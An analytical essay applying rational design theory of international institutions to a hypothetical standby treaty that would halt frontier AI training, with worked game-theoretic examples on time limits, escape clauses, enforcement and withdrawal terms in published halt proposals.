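# Rational design theory and the terms of a standby AI halt treaty

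## What a standby AI halt treaty is and how theory explains treaty design

A standby AI halt treaty is an agreement that states negotiate and ratify in advance. It stays dormant until some event or decision activates it, and then it obliges its parties to stop frontier AI training. Frontier training produces the most capable models of the day and takes thousands of specialized chips. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty can take years, and governments might not have that long once they become frightened of AI, so they do this work early.

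The treaty has a dormant stage and an active stage, which place very different demands on its parties. During the dormant stage, the parties go on training AI models as they please. They may have preparatory duties, such as declaring where their AI chips are or admitting inspectors to data centers, because nobody can verify a halt on its first day without knowing where the chips are. Otherwise, membership demands little of them. On activation, companies must immediately stop their largest training runs, and each government starts to wonder whether its rivals have really stopped too. A state can agree to the terms in good faith while they demand little, then find on the day the halt begins that it no longer wants to comply.

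### Whether such a treaty exists

No such treaty appears to exist, and the nearest things to it are proposals by researchers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text of a halt agreement that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs.

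They want the text to be ready for when governments have the political will to adopt it, which they say is absent today. Leaders would still have to negotiate and ratify this draft after they became alarmed, whereas the parties to a standby treaty would already have done both. The proposal closest in name to a standby treaty is the "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of the conditions under which states might loosen limits on AI, Finke (2026) remarks that how a halt should end has had less attention than how it should begin.

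Governments are much further away. The most important talks are between the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are otherwise nearly identical. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

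The November round added a little. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

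Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Rivalry continued in the same week. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

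The most concrete commitments of the period come from companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), US officials met on 3 December with signatories of a White House accord on AI, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. No foreign government is a party to the accord.

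None of these announcements limits AI training. The incident channel is probably the most useful to a future standby treaty, because a serious incident is an obvious candidate for the trigger of a halt. Two governments that already have a way to report incidents would spend less time arguing about whether one had happened. It is unclear what the "joint guardrails" will become, if anything.

### The problem of writing terms early

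Suppose that the political will did appear. Which terms could states fix now, when nobody knows what AI will look like at activation?

The training threshold illustrates this difficulty. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low. It is below the computation used to train some well-known models. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. But algorithms and data improve, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year, and a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models throughout a standby treaty's dormant period. If training efficiency tripled every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), then after three years a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP achieved at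 signing. A limit that ruled out a new DeepSeek-R1 at signing would then permit a model equivalent to one trained at signing with almost seven times DeepSeek-R1's computation.

If the parties left the number blank until activation, they would have to negotiate the treaty's central term during an emergency, which is what they signed it to avoid. Other terms, such as who may inspect a data center, how the members vote and how much notice a departing state must give, go out of date more slowly because they do not depend much on advances in algorithms. Any answer therefore has to consider each clause separately, and a theory of why treaties contain the clauses they do helps with that.

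### Rational design

Rational design is the theory that best fits the problem. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) presume that states use international institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. Treaties therefore differ because states choose particular features to solve particular problems. This view falls between two older ones. Constructivists hold that institutions shape states by spreading norms, while realists hold that institutions do little more than reflect the power of their strongest members. Koremenos and colleagues answer the realists by noting that states fight hard over design and that their decisions are difficult to undo. Germany and Japan still play modest roles in the United Nations because they could not reverse the 1944–45 decision to keep them off the Security Council. A standby treaty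 that gave its governing seats to the AI powers of the 2020s might leave some later power in the same position.

In their definition, an institution is an explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate and that prescribes, forbids or authorizes behavior. A dormant treaty fits this definition, but a tacit understanding between Washington and Beijing to slow down a little would not. The rules must also be "incentive compatible", meaning that over the long run members do better by keeping the institution than by abandoning it. For a standby treaty, this test applies in the second stage, after members have begun to lose something by halting.

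Designs vary along five dimensions, and the draft by Scher and colleagues contains a choice on each.

- Membership is the question of who belongs. The draft begins with a coalition under American and Chinese leadership and aims for global participation.
- Scope is the range of issues that the agreement covers. The draft takes in large training runs, the chips that make them possible, and research that would advance AI toward superintelligence.
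- Centralization is the extent to which a single body performs important tasks. It need not involve enforcement; the International Monetary Fund, for example, collects figures on its members' payments so that each state need not gather its own. In the draft a technical body coordinates restrictions and verification.
- Control concerns how members take collective decisions, above all through votes and vetoes. The draft gives this power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China.
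- Flexibility is the way in which an agreement lets states respond to new circumstances. The draft allows its members to change the training thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

Koremenos and colleagues trace these choices to six features of the situation that states face.

| Cause | What it means | Example in an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution problem | States disagree over which of several possible agreements to choose, because each divides the gains differently. | A halt at today's frontier preserves the American lead, which Finke takes to be about seven months. A halt that first lets China catch up erases it. |
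| Enforcement problem | States have an incentive to cheat on an agreement that benefits all of them. | A state that goes on training while the others stop could take the lead. |
| Number of actors | Many states, or very unequal ones, affect one another on the issue. | If only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably within a couple of years. |
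| Uncertainty about behavior | States do not know whether others are doing what they promised. | A government cannot easily tell from outside whether a rival's data center is training a new model or running an old one. |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | States do not know what consequences their own actions, others' actions or the institution's actions will have. | Nobody knows which scale of training is dangerous. |
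| Uncertainty about preferences | States do not know what other states want. | A government that calls for a halt may fear AI, or may want to stop a rival that is ahead. |

Distribution and uncertainty are separate problems. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, Canada and the United States know how many salmon there are off the West Coast but disagree over how to divide the catch. When Japan and the United States develop a missile defense together, they have agreed on the shares but do not know whether the research will work. An AI halt involves both problems, because Washington and Beijing are uncertain about the danger, and even perfect knowledge of it would not settle whose lead the halt should preserve.

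The enforcement problem has a measure. Take two states that deal with each other repeatedly. Each receives R in every period in which both comply. A state that cheats receives a larger amount, T, once; cooperation then collapses for good and it receives a smaller amount, P, in every later period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is the better choice when

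δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the minimum patience the agreement requires. Koremenos and colleagues treat this minimum as a property of the issue, separate from how patient the states actually are. With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the minimum is 0.5. If T, the prize for cheating, rises to 21, the minimum rises to 0.9.

The minimum changes when a standby treaty is activated. While the treaty is dormant, there is almost nothing to cheat on, so T is barely larger than R. Activation raises T sharply. P matters too, because a secret training run might give the cheater an advantage that outlasts the treaty's collapse. If P rises all the way to R, the fraction equals 1, and no state is patient enough to comply. Koremenos and colleagues describe a similar extreme in arms control, where a first strike could paralyze the opponent and enforcement therefore matters far more than how many weapons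 each side may keep. Whether a hidden training run could be that decisive depends on facts about AI that the theory does not cover.

Koremenos and colleagues derive sixteen conjectures from the causes and dimensions, each a testable prediction of how one cause affects one design feature when all else is equal. One is that centralization increases with uncertainty about behavior, since a common source of information lets states tell cheating from error. For an AI halt, that points toward a shared inspectorate for chips. The conjectures can also conflict. Membership should be small when the enforcement problem is severe but large when the distribution problem is severe, since more members create more room for trade-offs. An AI halt has both problems, and one membership rule cannot solve both. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different feature for each problem, such as restricted membership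 against cheating and wider scope to compensate the losers. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty widened its scope in a similar way by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

### Two kinds of flexibility

The argument about a standby treaty mostly concerns flexibility, which comes in two forms. Adaptive flexibility lets a member deal with a shock while the agreement stays as it is. The standard example is the escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation for a time while remaining in the treaty. A government facing a surge of steel imports can use one to protect its industry while the rest of the trade regime carries on. Transformative flexibility lets the members remake the agreement itself, through renegotiation clauses or through sunset provisions, under which the agreement ends unless the members negotiate and ratify it again. International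 commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years. Withdrawal clauses, which let a party leave altogether, are a more drastic protection. Koremenos and colleagues class them as a means of state control, but add that such features blend into flexibility.

Adaptive and transformative flexibility would work differently in an AI halt than in trade. An escape clause in a trade agreement is tolerable because one country's steel tariff does limited harm to everyone else. But a party that suspended its halt for a year, perhaps to build a defense against cyberattacks, might train the system that the halt was meant to prevent. Adaptive flexibility is therefore riskier here than in the theory's original examples, at least if it covers the largest training runs. Transformative flexibility looks safer in the dormant period, when the parties could revise an outdated threshold every few years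 without anyone stopping or restarting training. After activation, an expiry date would let every developer prepare to resume training on that day.

There are four positions on how states should write such a treaty. Some recommend time limits and escape clauses because they think states will not accept a rigid commitment about a technology they cannot foresee. Others want binding terms, with no expiry date and serious consequences for leaving, because the temptation to leave will be greatest when the halt matters most. A third group would decide separately for each term how binding and precise to make it and how much authority to give third parties, which are the three measures used in the companion theory of legalization. A fourth group doubts that design theory can guide such a treaty at all. They can cite Koremenos and colleagues, who exclude crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm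 longer-term ones, because a standby halt would probably begin in such a crisis.

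## The case for time limits and escape clauses

A government that signs a standby halt treaty promises to stop developing frontier AI before it knows how valuable that development will be. When the treaty is activated, frontier AI might add a little to economic growth or might decide wars, and the government might lead the field or trail it by two years. Supporters of time limits and escape clauses would rather have a treaty that expires or allows exceptions than a stricter one that nobody signs.

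### When states want flexibility

Rational design supports this view with three conjectures. One of them, F1, is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. Koremenos and colleagues derive it from a dilemma. A state that locks itself into an agreement may later suffer unexpected losses or find that most of the gains go to others, but a state that refuses to agree gives up the benefits of cooperating. If the parties can adjust the agreement when something goes wrong, they can cooperate without binding themselves to terms that may later harm them.

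F1 depends on risk aversion. A risk-averse state prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result, and Koremenos and colleagues assume that states behave this way when they create institutions. A risk-neutral government would see no reason to give anything up for protection against a loss if an equal gain were just as likely.

However, they expect risk-averse states to avoid rigid commitments altogether when uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low. Flexibility becomes important when uncertainty is lower and the benefits are higher, because there is then a bargain worth protecting. They do not discuss the case where both are high, which is how an AI halt would look to a government that takes the danger seriously. A government that doubts the danger expects little benefit from a halt, so by their reasoning it would stay out of a rigid treaty. Many governments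 probably doubt the danger now, before any serious incident. Flexible terms might bring some of them in, but a government that sees nothing to gain from a halt has no reason to join even a treaty it can easily leave.

F2 is the conjecture that flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem, and it applies even when the states face no uncertainty about the agreement. It addresses a puzzle raised by the political scientist James Fearon. States keep their promises when they care about their future dealings with one another, a concern known as the shadow of the future. But states that expect an agreement to last also bargain harder over its terms, because they will live with the result for longer. A shorter agreement lowers the stakes. Suppose Washington and Beijing disagree about whether to halt at once or after China has caught up, and getting its way is worth 1 a year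 to either government. If each gives next year 0.9 of the weight of this year, winning the argument over a permanent halt is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Winning it over a five-year halt is worth about 4.1, so each government has less than half as much reason to hold out.

A shorter agreement might also weaken the threat that deters cheating, since there is less future cooperation to lose. Koremenos and colleagues cite a model by Busch and Koremenos in which, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements still gives states enough reason to comply. The argument is weaker if an advantage won in the first round carries over into the next. If a five-year halt preserved the American lead, the United States would still have it in the following negotiation, and China would know this when it bargained over the first five years.

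F3 is the conjecture that flexibility decreases with the number of states. Renegotiation takes longer with more parties, and each can hold up the deal to demand a larger share. Escape clauses also work less well, because every member has an incentive to read them more broadly than the drafters intended, and that incentive grows with the number of members. Koremenos and colleagues observe that commodity agreements, which involve about forty countries, are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7 economies. They think the number of members may make little difference to withdrawal clauses.

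The number of members therefore affects how flexible an AI halt can be. The United States and China alone could reopen their terms every few years without too much difficulty. Finke instead assumes that the members of NATO sign along with China, which makes 33 parties, a group that looks more like a commodity agreement than the G-7. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that large groups rely on a central body for flexibility. That body could adjust the terms itself or check that members use escape clauses honestly.

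### Renegotiating once states know who gains

F1 and F2 are general tendencies. Barbara Koremenos, one of the three founders of rational design, had already formally modeled one mechanism behind them in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Her model covers states that expect to gain from cooperating but do not know how the gains will be divided.

The states choose at the start between a single agreement that covers two periods and two agreements of one period each, with a burdensome renegotiation in between. During the first period, they see who is benefiting from the agreement. If they signed the long agreement, a disappointed state can only accept the terms or break the agreement. If they signed the short one, they use what they have learned to rewrite the terms. The more uncertain they were at the start about how the gains would be divided, the more they benefit from the shorter agreement.

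In the model, noise is variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If a state's economy declines after it signs a trade agreement, the cause may be the agreement or a bad harvest. The noisier the setting, the harder it is to tell how the agreement is working, and the less the parties gain from meeting again to discuss it. Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which began with a 25-year term.

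A treaty can allow for learning without an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty, as Koremenos and colleagues describe it, has no fixed term, but its drafters expected to learn from it. For the first thirty years its parties met regularly and could change it only by unanimous consent. In that period they added, among other things, a ban on extracting resources. Since then any member has been able to press for renegotiation under majority rule, with a much better idea of the treaty's benefits and drawbacks.

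The model supports renegotiation of an AI halt because nobody can say in advance who would gain. A halt might freeze the American lead, or it might let China catch up by improving its algorithms and building data centers while the largest American training runs were paused. But the noise would also be considerable. If China had fallen further behind three years into a halt, the cause might be the halt or American limits on chip exports, and the two governments would have strong incentives to disagree about which.

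The model also assumes that states learn by living under the agreement. A dormant treaty halts nothing, so after ten years its parties would have learned almost nothing about how a halt divides the gains, even if they had learned a lot about AI. The argument therefore supports a review a few years after activation much better than it supports an expiry date that falls before activation.

### A time limit as insurance

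A later model fits the dormant stage better because the change comes from outside the agreement. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) starts from the observation that states may refuse to sign an agreement if they foresee that unpredictable things will happen afterward. A finite duration insures them, since a state that has had bad luck is not bound by the old terms indefinitely. The model predicts that states will use finite durations more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse, and less often when a finite duration is more burdensome. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of treaties, with favorable results.

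An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of such insurance. A treaty yields 10 in each of two periods, and two states split it 5–5 at signing. In the second period, events outside their control may change the split. With probability q it becomes 9–1, with the same probability it becomes 1–9, and otherwise it stays at 5–5. The states could instead sign for one period and renegotiate before the second, which would restore the 5–5 split but reduce each state's payoff by k. They lose k whether or not the split has moved, much as a homeowner pays for insurance whether or not the house burns down.

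Let the value that a state puts on a payoff be its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. This makes the states risk-averse. A state that signed for both periods can expect a second-period value of

(1 − 2q)√5 + q√9 + q√1 = √5 − 2q(√5 − 2).

A state that signed for one period and renegotiates gets √(5 − k) for certain. Renegotiation is therefore the better choice when

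k < 5 − [√5 − 2q(√5 − 2)]².

If q is 0.10, the two-period treaty gives a risk-averse state an expected utility of about 2.19, the same as a certain payoff of 4.79. The state would give up as much as 0.21 to remove the risk, or as much as 0.51 if q is 0.25. A risk-neutral state would give up nothing, because its average payoff without renegotiation is already 5.

The result is sensitive to the details, as some variations show.

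| Situation in the second period | Probability of each bad or good turn (q) | Most that a state would pay to renegotiate (k) |
|---|---|---|
| The split may move to 9–1 or 1–9, and talks restore 5–5. | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| The split may move to 9–1 or 1–9, and talks restore 5–5. | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| The split may move only to 6–4 or 4–6, and talks restore 5–5. | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| The split may move to 9–1 or 1–9, but talks move it back only to 7–3 or 3–7, because the luckier state bargains from strength. | 0.25 | 0.40 |
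| The split may move to 9–1 or 1–9, but noise hides half of the changes and the states leave those alone. | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Small changes are hardly worth insuring against, and noise cuts the value of renegotiation by more than half. In the fourth case, talks that undo only half of the change still provide most of the value of full restoration, because a risk-averse state cares most about avoiding the worst outcome. This strengthens the case for time limits, even if a state that had pulled ahead in AI would never agree to an equal split again.

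So far k has stood for the time and trouble of negotiating. A halt treaty that expires carries a much larger risk, that the talks may fail and the halt may end. Suppose that talks are free but sometimes collapse, leaving both states with a payoff of zero. With q at 0.25, the two-period treaty is better unless the chance of collapse is below about 5 percent. With q at 0.10, that threshold falls to about 2 percent. If unrestrained AI is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, zero is too high a payoff for a collapse.

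These percentages assume that the states could have agreed to the longer treaty. If they would never have signed it, the alternative to a short treaty is no treaty, and a short treaty is clearly better, even with a fair chance of collapse. Much of the case for a time limit, such as five years, therefore depends on whether governments would refuse to sign a permanent halt.

### Escape clauses that cost something to use

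Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked when states would want an escape clause and how it should work. They think renegotiating a whole agreement is a much more burdensome way to get flexibility than using an escape clause, and is less likely to succeed.

In their model, two governments set barriers against each other's goods. Each wants low barriers abroad and must weigh its consumers' interests against those of a domestic firm that lobbies for protection. Each would do best by raising its own barriers while the other's stayed low, but both are better off when both keep barriers low than when both raise them. Lobbying pressure varies randomly from period to period. A government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much it or its partner will face later.

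If a treaty has no escape clause and any breach ends cooperation for good, the governments must be patient enough to resist the strongest temptation that might ever arise. With the payoffs used earlier in the formula for minimum patience, each government receives 3 a period if both comply and 1 a period after the treaty collapses. Cheating adds 1 to a government's payoff in an ordinary period and 6 in a rare bad one. To resist the larger temptation, a government needs a δ of at least 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, where δ is again the weight it gives to the next period. Governments with a δ of 0.6 can keep the treaty in ordinary periods but will lose it in the first bad one.

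An escape clause gives a government a third option, which is to raise its barriers for one period and publicly pay a penalty, k. Its partner tolerates this, partly because it may need the same relief one day, and cooperation resumes in the next period. The government now compares its gain from raising barriers, the penalty, and the value of keeping the treaty, which Rosendorff and Milner call K. In the example, bad periods are rare, so keeping the treaty is worth about 2 more per period than letting it collapse, and K is about 0.6 × 2/(1 − 0.6) = 3.

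| Penalty for using the clause (k) | Ordinary period (gain from raising barriers is 1) | Bad period (gain is 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The government uses the clause. | The government uses the clause. |
| 2 | The government complies. | The government uses the clause, pays, and returns. |
| 5 | The government complies. | The government abandons the treaty. |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is below 1, governments use it all the time and the treaty restrains nobody. If the penalty is above 3, the clause has no effect, because a government in trouble would rather leave the treaty than accept the penalty. Between 1 and 3, governments comply in ordinary times and use the clause in bad times instead of leaving. In the model, this works even for impatient governments as long as the penalty does not exceed K, a limit that falls as they care less about the future.

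A government pays the penalty voluntarily, because a breach without payment would end the treaty, so no outside authority has to collect it. The institution confirms to the other members that the government paid.

Before the trade game starts, the two governments bargain over the size of the penalty, k. Identical governments choose the penalty that makes the treaty most valuable to both, up to K. Governments that differ in how easily lobbies can capture them would disagree, with the more easily captured one wanting a lower penalty. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that the clause makes the original bargain easier to strike, because governments that can escape a bad result later have less reason to fight over every term now. This fits F2.

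Trade history gives the penalty argument some support. Article XIX, the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), required a country that used it to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Members invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could also impose duties on foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices. These duties required no compensation, and members imposed them more than two thousand times from 1970 on. In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, members made Article XIX easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

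Most arms control treaties lack escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner give as examples the Antiballistic Missile Treaty, most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces treaties. Some of these have time limits or let a party withdraw, but none seems to let a party suspend its obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the public and interest groups are less involved and the military often takes part in the negotiations.

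By that reasoning, an AI halt might need an escape clause more than a missile treaty does. A halt would hurt large companies, their investors and the many businesses that expected better models, and all of them would lobby against it. The pressure could also rise suddenly, for example if a recession began during the halt.

However, the model assumes that cooperation can resume where it left off. A government can lower a tariff again, but a government that used an escape clause for a large training run would still have the trained AI system afterwards, and its partner might reasonably decide that further cooperation was not worth much.

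GATT's form of compensation would also work poorly in a halt. A country that raised one tariff could compensate by lowering another, which served the purpose of the agreement. The nearest equivalent in a halt would be to let the other parties do a large training run, which would defeat its purpose. A penalty would have to take some other form, such as shutting down chips elsewhere or paying money, and be large enough to deter a run that could be worth a great deal. An escape clause for smaller obligations, such as a deadline for admitting inspectors, would fit the model much better.

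### Finke's five-year limit

Finke's proposal of July 2026 includes a time limit but no escape clause. The NATO states and China would sign an agreement capping the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke assumes that the parties cannot physically stop one another from training, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for loosening the cap. These conditions would have to address the danger of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw earlier if extraordinary events justified it.

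Finke borrows the two-step structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties did not know enough to commit to specific cuts, so they committed to research and settled the binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would have the restrictions apply from the first day and the parties postpone only the decision about how to loosen them. He also expects a few years under the cap to show how the restrictions affect safety research, which should help the parties write better conditions. This resembles the learning in Koremenos's model, except that the parties would learn mainly about risk and less about who gains.

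Finke chose this combination after using four criteria to grade several ways of loosening or ending a cap. In his order of importance, the criteria are accuracy (how well a condition captures whether the parties have dealt with the risks), preservation of sovereignty (whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out), verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used the same device successfully).

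| Way of loosening or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Proof of progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

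A fixed time limit does badly on the criterion Finke considers most important, since five years may pass without anyone making AI safer. He proposes one as a stopgap, to give the parties time to agree on accurate conditions. His grades are his own judgments, not based on a formal model or data. He includes a withdrawal clause mostly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and he would leave it out if no such country existed.

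Finke raises the most serious problem with the time limit. If AI developers were confident that the parties would not renew the agreement, they could spend its last years preparing to resume. A cap on computation would not stop them from improving algorithms, collecting data or buying chips. If algorithms made training three times as efficient each year (again an invented rate), five years of progress would make each unit of computation 243 times as productive on the day the cap ended. Developers could then apply all of that progress at once to the largest runs they could afford. Finke would prefer to raise the cap in steps. He suggests that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover the preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. He also worries that everyone with an interest in the outcome would lobby around a known end date.

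The end date would also favor any government that wanted to resume training. Under Finke's terms, the halt would continue only if the parties agreed, so any one of them could end it by refusing both the relaxation conditions and the extension. As a partial remedy, he suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough. The United States and China would surely both be in that subset, so each could still end the halt alone.

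A standby treaty would have to settle when the five years begin, a question that Finke's agreement avoids because its cap applies from the start. If the clock started at signing, the treaty might expire before anyone needed it, and governments would have to ratify it again without an emergency to persuade their legislatures. If it started at activation, the parties would have five years of certainty when they most needed it, and would face expiry only after they had seen what a halt was like. Finke's worry about developers would still apply, but it depends on developers being confident that the halt will end. Keeping the halt in force unless the parties voted to end it would weaken that confidence, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

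## The case for an unlimited term and costly exit

Some treaty designers would give an AI halt no end date and attach serious consequences to leaving. Strict terms may put off some governments, but these designers worry more about a member that waits until its rivals have shut down their largest training runs and then resumes its own. Most treaties can survive such a member, but a halt might not, because if a single training run can give one country a lasting advantage, every other member has a reason to resume first.

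A halt also depends on each side doing exactly what it promised. If a country promises to cut a tariff by ten points and cuts it by nine, its trading partner still gets most of what it bargained for. If China cancels 95 percent of its large training runs and completes the rest, the United States may get almost nothing, because those could be the runs that mattered. This need for exact performance favors binding, specific rules. But an AI halt also involves great uncertainty, which, according to conjecture F1, leads states toward flexible terms instead.

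### How a possible ending weakens a halt

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if states care enough about future payoffs and think it likely enough that they will still be dealing with each other. A time limit makes the second condition harder to meet and does not affect the first.

An invented example shows by how much. In each term of a treaty, a state receives 4 if both sides comply, 6 if it cheats on a state that complies, and 2 if both cheat. A cheater therefore gains 2 at once. Afterwards both sides cheat, and it loses 2 in every later term for which the treaty would have survived. Let δ again be the weight a state gives to the next term, and let p be the chance that the parties renew the treaty when a term ends. If they do not renew it, both go back to racing whatever they did before, so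 a state that has complied gets no reward for it. The expected loss from cheating is

2δp + 2(δp)² + 2(δp)³ + … = 2δp/(1 − δp),

which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when

δp ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Chance of renewal (p) | δp | Expected later loss from cheating | What a state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (an unlimited treaty) | 0.80 | 8.0 | It complies. |
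| 90 percent | 0.72 | 5.1 | It complies. |
| 70 percent | 0.56 | 2.5 | It complies. |
| 60 percent | 0.48 | 1.8 | It cheats. |
| Zero (a final term) | 0 | 0 | It cheats. |

A state in the fourth row cheats only because it doubts that the treaty will last. It is just as patient as one in the first row and has the same benefits on offer under the treaty.

In the last row, if both states expect cheating in the final term, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the term before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Fearon gives this effect little weight because it disappears when the model changes slightly, for instance when the states are unsure which period will be the last. A treaty's expiry date is public, but nobody knows whether the parties will renew, so a fixed-term halt probably belongs in one of the middle rows. An unlimited treaty does not quite belong in the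 first row either, since a member may still withdraw.

The temptation to cheat in this example is mild for an AI halt. If the payoff from cheating were 12, δp would have to be at least 0.8. An unlimited treaty would only just meet that requirement, and any doubt about its survival would make cheating worthwhile. If the payoff were 20, the requirement would rise to about 0.89, and even an unlimited treaty between these two states would fall short. Supporters of strict terms therefore need a penalty as well as a long horizon. A penalty of 8 would reduce the payoff from 20 to 12, which the unlimited treaty could withstand. A treaty with a 60 percent chance of renewal would need a penalty of a little over 14, so the longer horizon makes a smaller penalty sufficient.

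### Article XV of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote both kinds of protection into Article XV of their draft agreement of November 2025. The article first gives the agreement unlimited duration, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They think making advanced AI reliably do what people intend may be a very hard problem, and that the five-year halt Finke proposes might be too short to solve it. Their text allows for a halt of decades, but world leaders could end it sooner if they came to believe a shorter one was enough.

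This is a good argument if ending an unlimited halt early is easier than extending a short one. Under the draft, amendments need consensus in the Executive Council, so an American government that came to think AI was safe would need Beijing's consent to lift the halt, or else have to withdraw. Choosing an unlimited term over a fixed one therefore trades the risk of the halt ending too soon for the risk of it lasting too long. Anyone who shares the drafters' view of AI will readily choose the unlimited term.

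Only the treaty's duration and exit terms are rigid. A review conference would meet every three years, and a technical body could change definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto.

A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The wording closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the departing state is the sole judge of whether such events have occurred. It must give 12 months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

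A long notice period matters because cheating pays best when the other side is slow to respond. In Fearon's model, a cheater keeps its advantage for Δ years before the other side notices and reacts. Let z be what the agreement is worth to a state each year, a what the state receives while it cheats unanswered, c its yearly loss once cooperation has collapsed, and r the rate at which it discounts the future. The state complies when

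Δ ≤ (1/r) × ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose r is 10 percent, z is 0.5 and c is 1. If cheating brings in 2 a year, the state complies even when the others would need almost seven years to react. If it brings in 10, they must react within about 18 months, and if it brings in 50, within about four months. A state with a worse side of the bargain is harder to keep in compliance. If z is only 0.2 and cheating brings in 10, the others must react within about 14 months instead of 18. A halt that preserved the American lead would therefore leave China more tempted to cheat than the United States, at least if both stood to gain the same amount from cheating.

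A one-year notice period gives the other states a year to react before the departing state may resume training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half the notice period. Notice does not protect against a state that cheats secretly.

The harshest part of Article XV requires the departing state, during those 12 months, to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft sets a low threshold for a large cluster, forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. In effect, a state that leaves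 gives up its AI industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond what they readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

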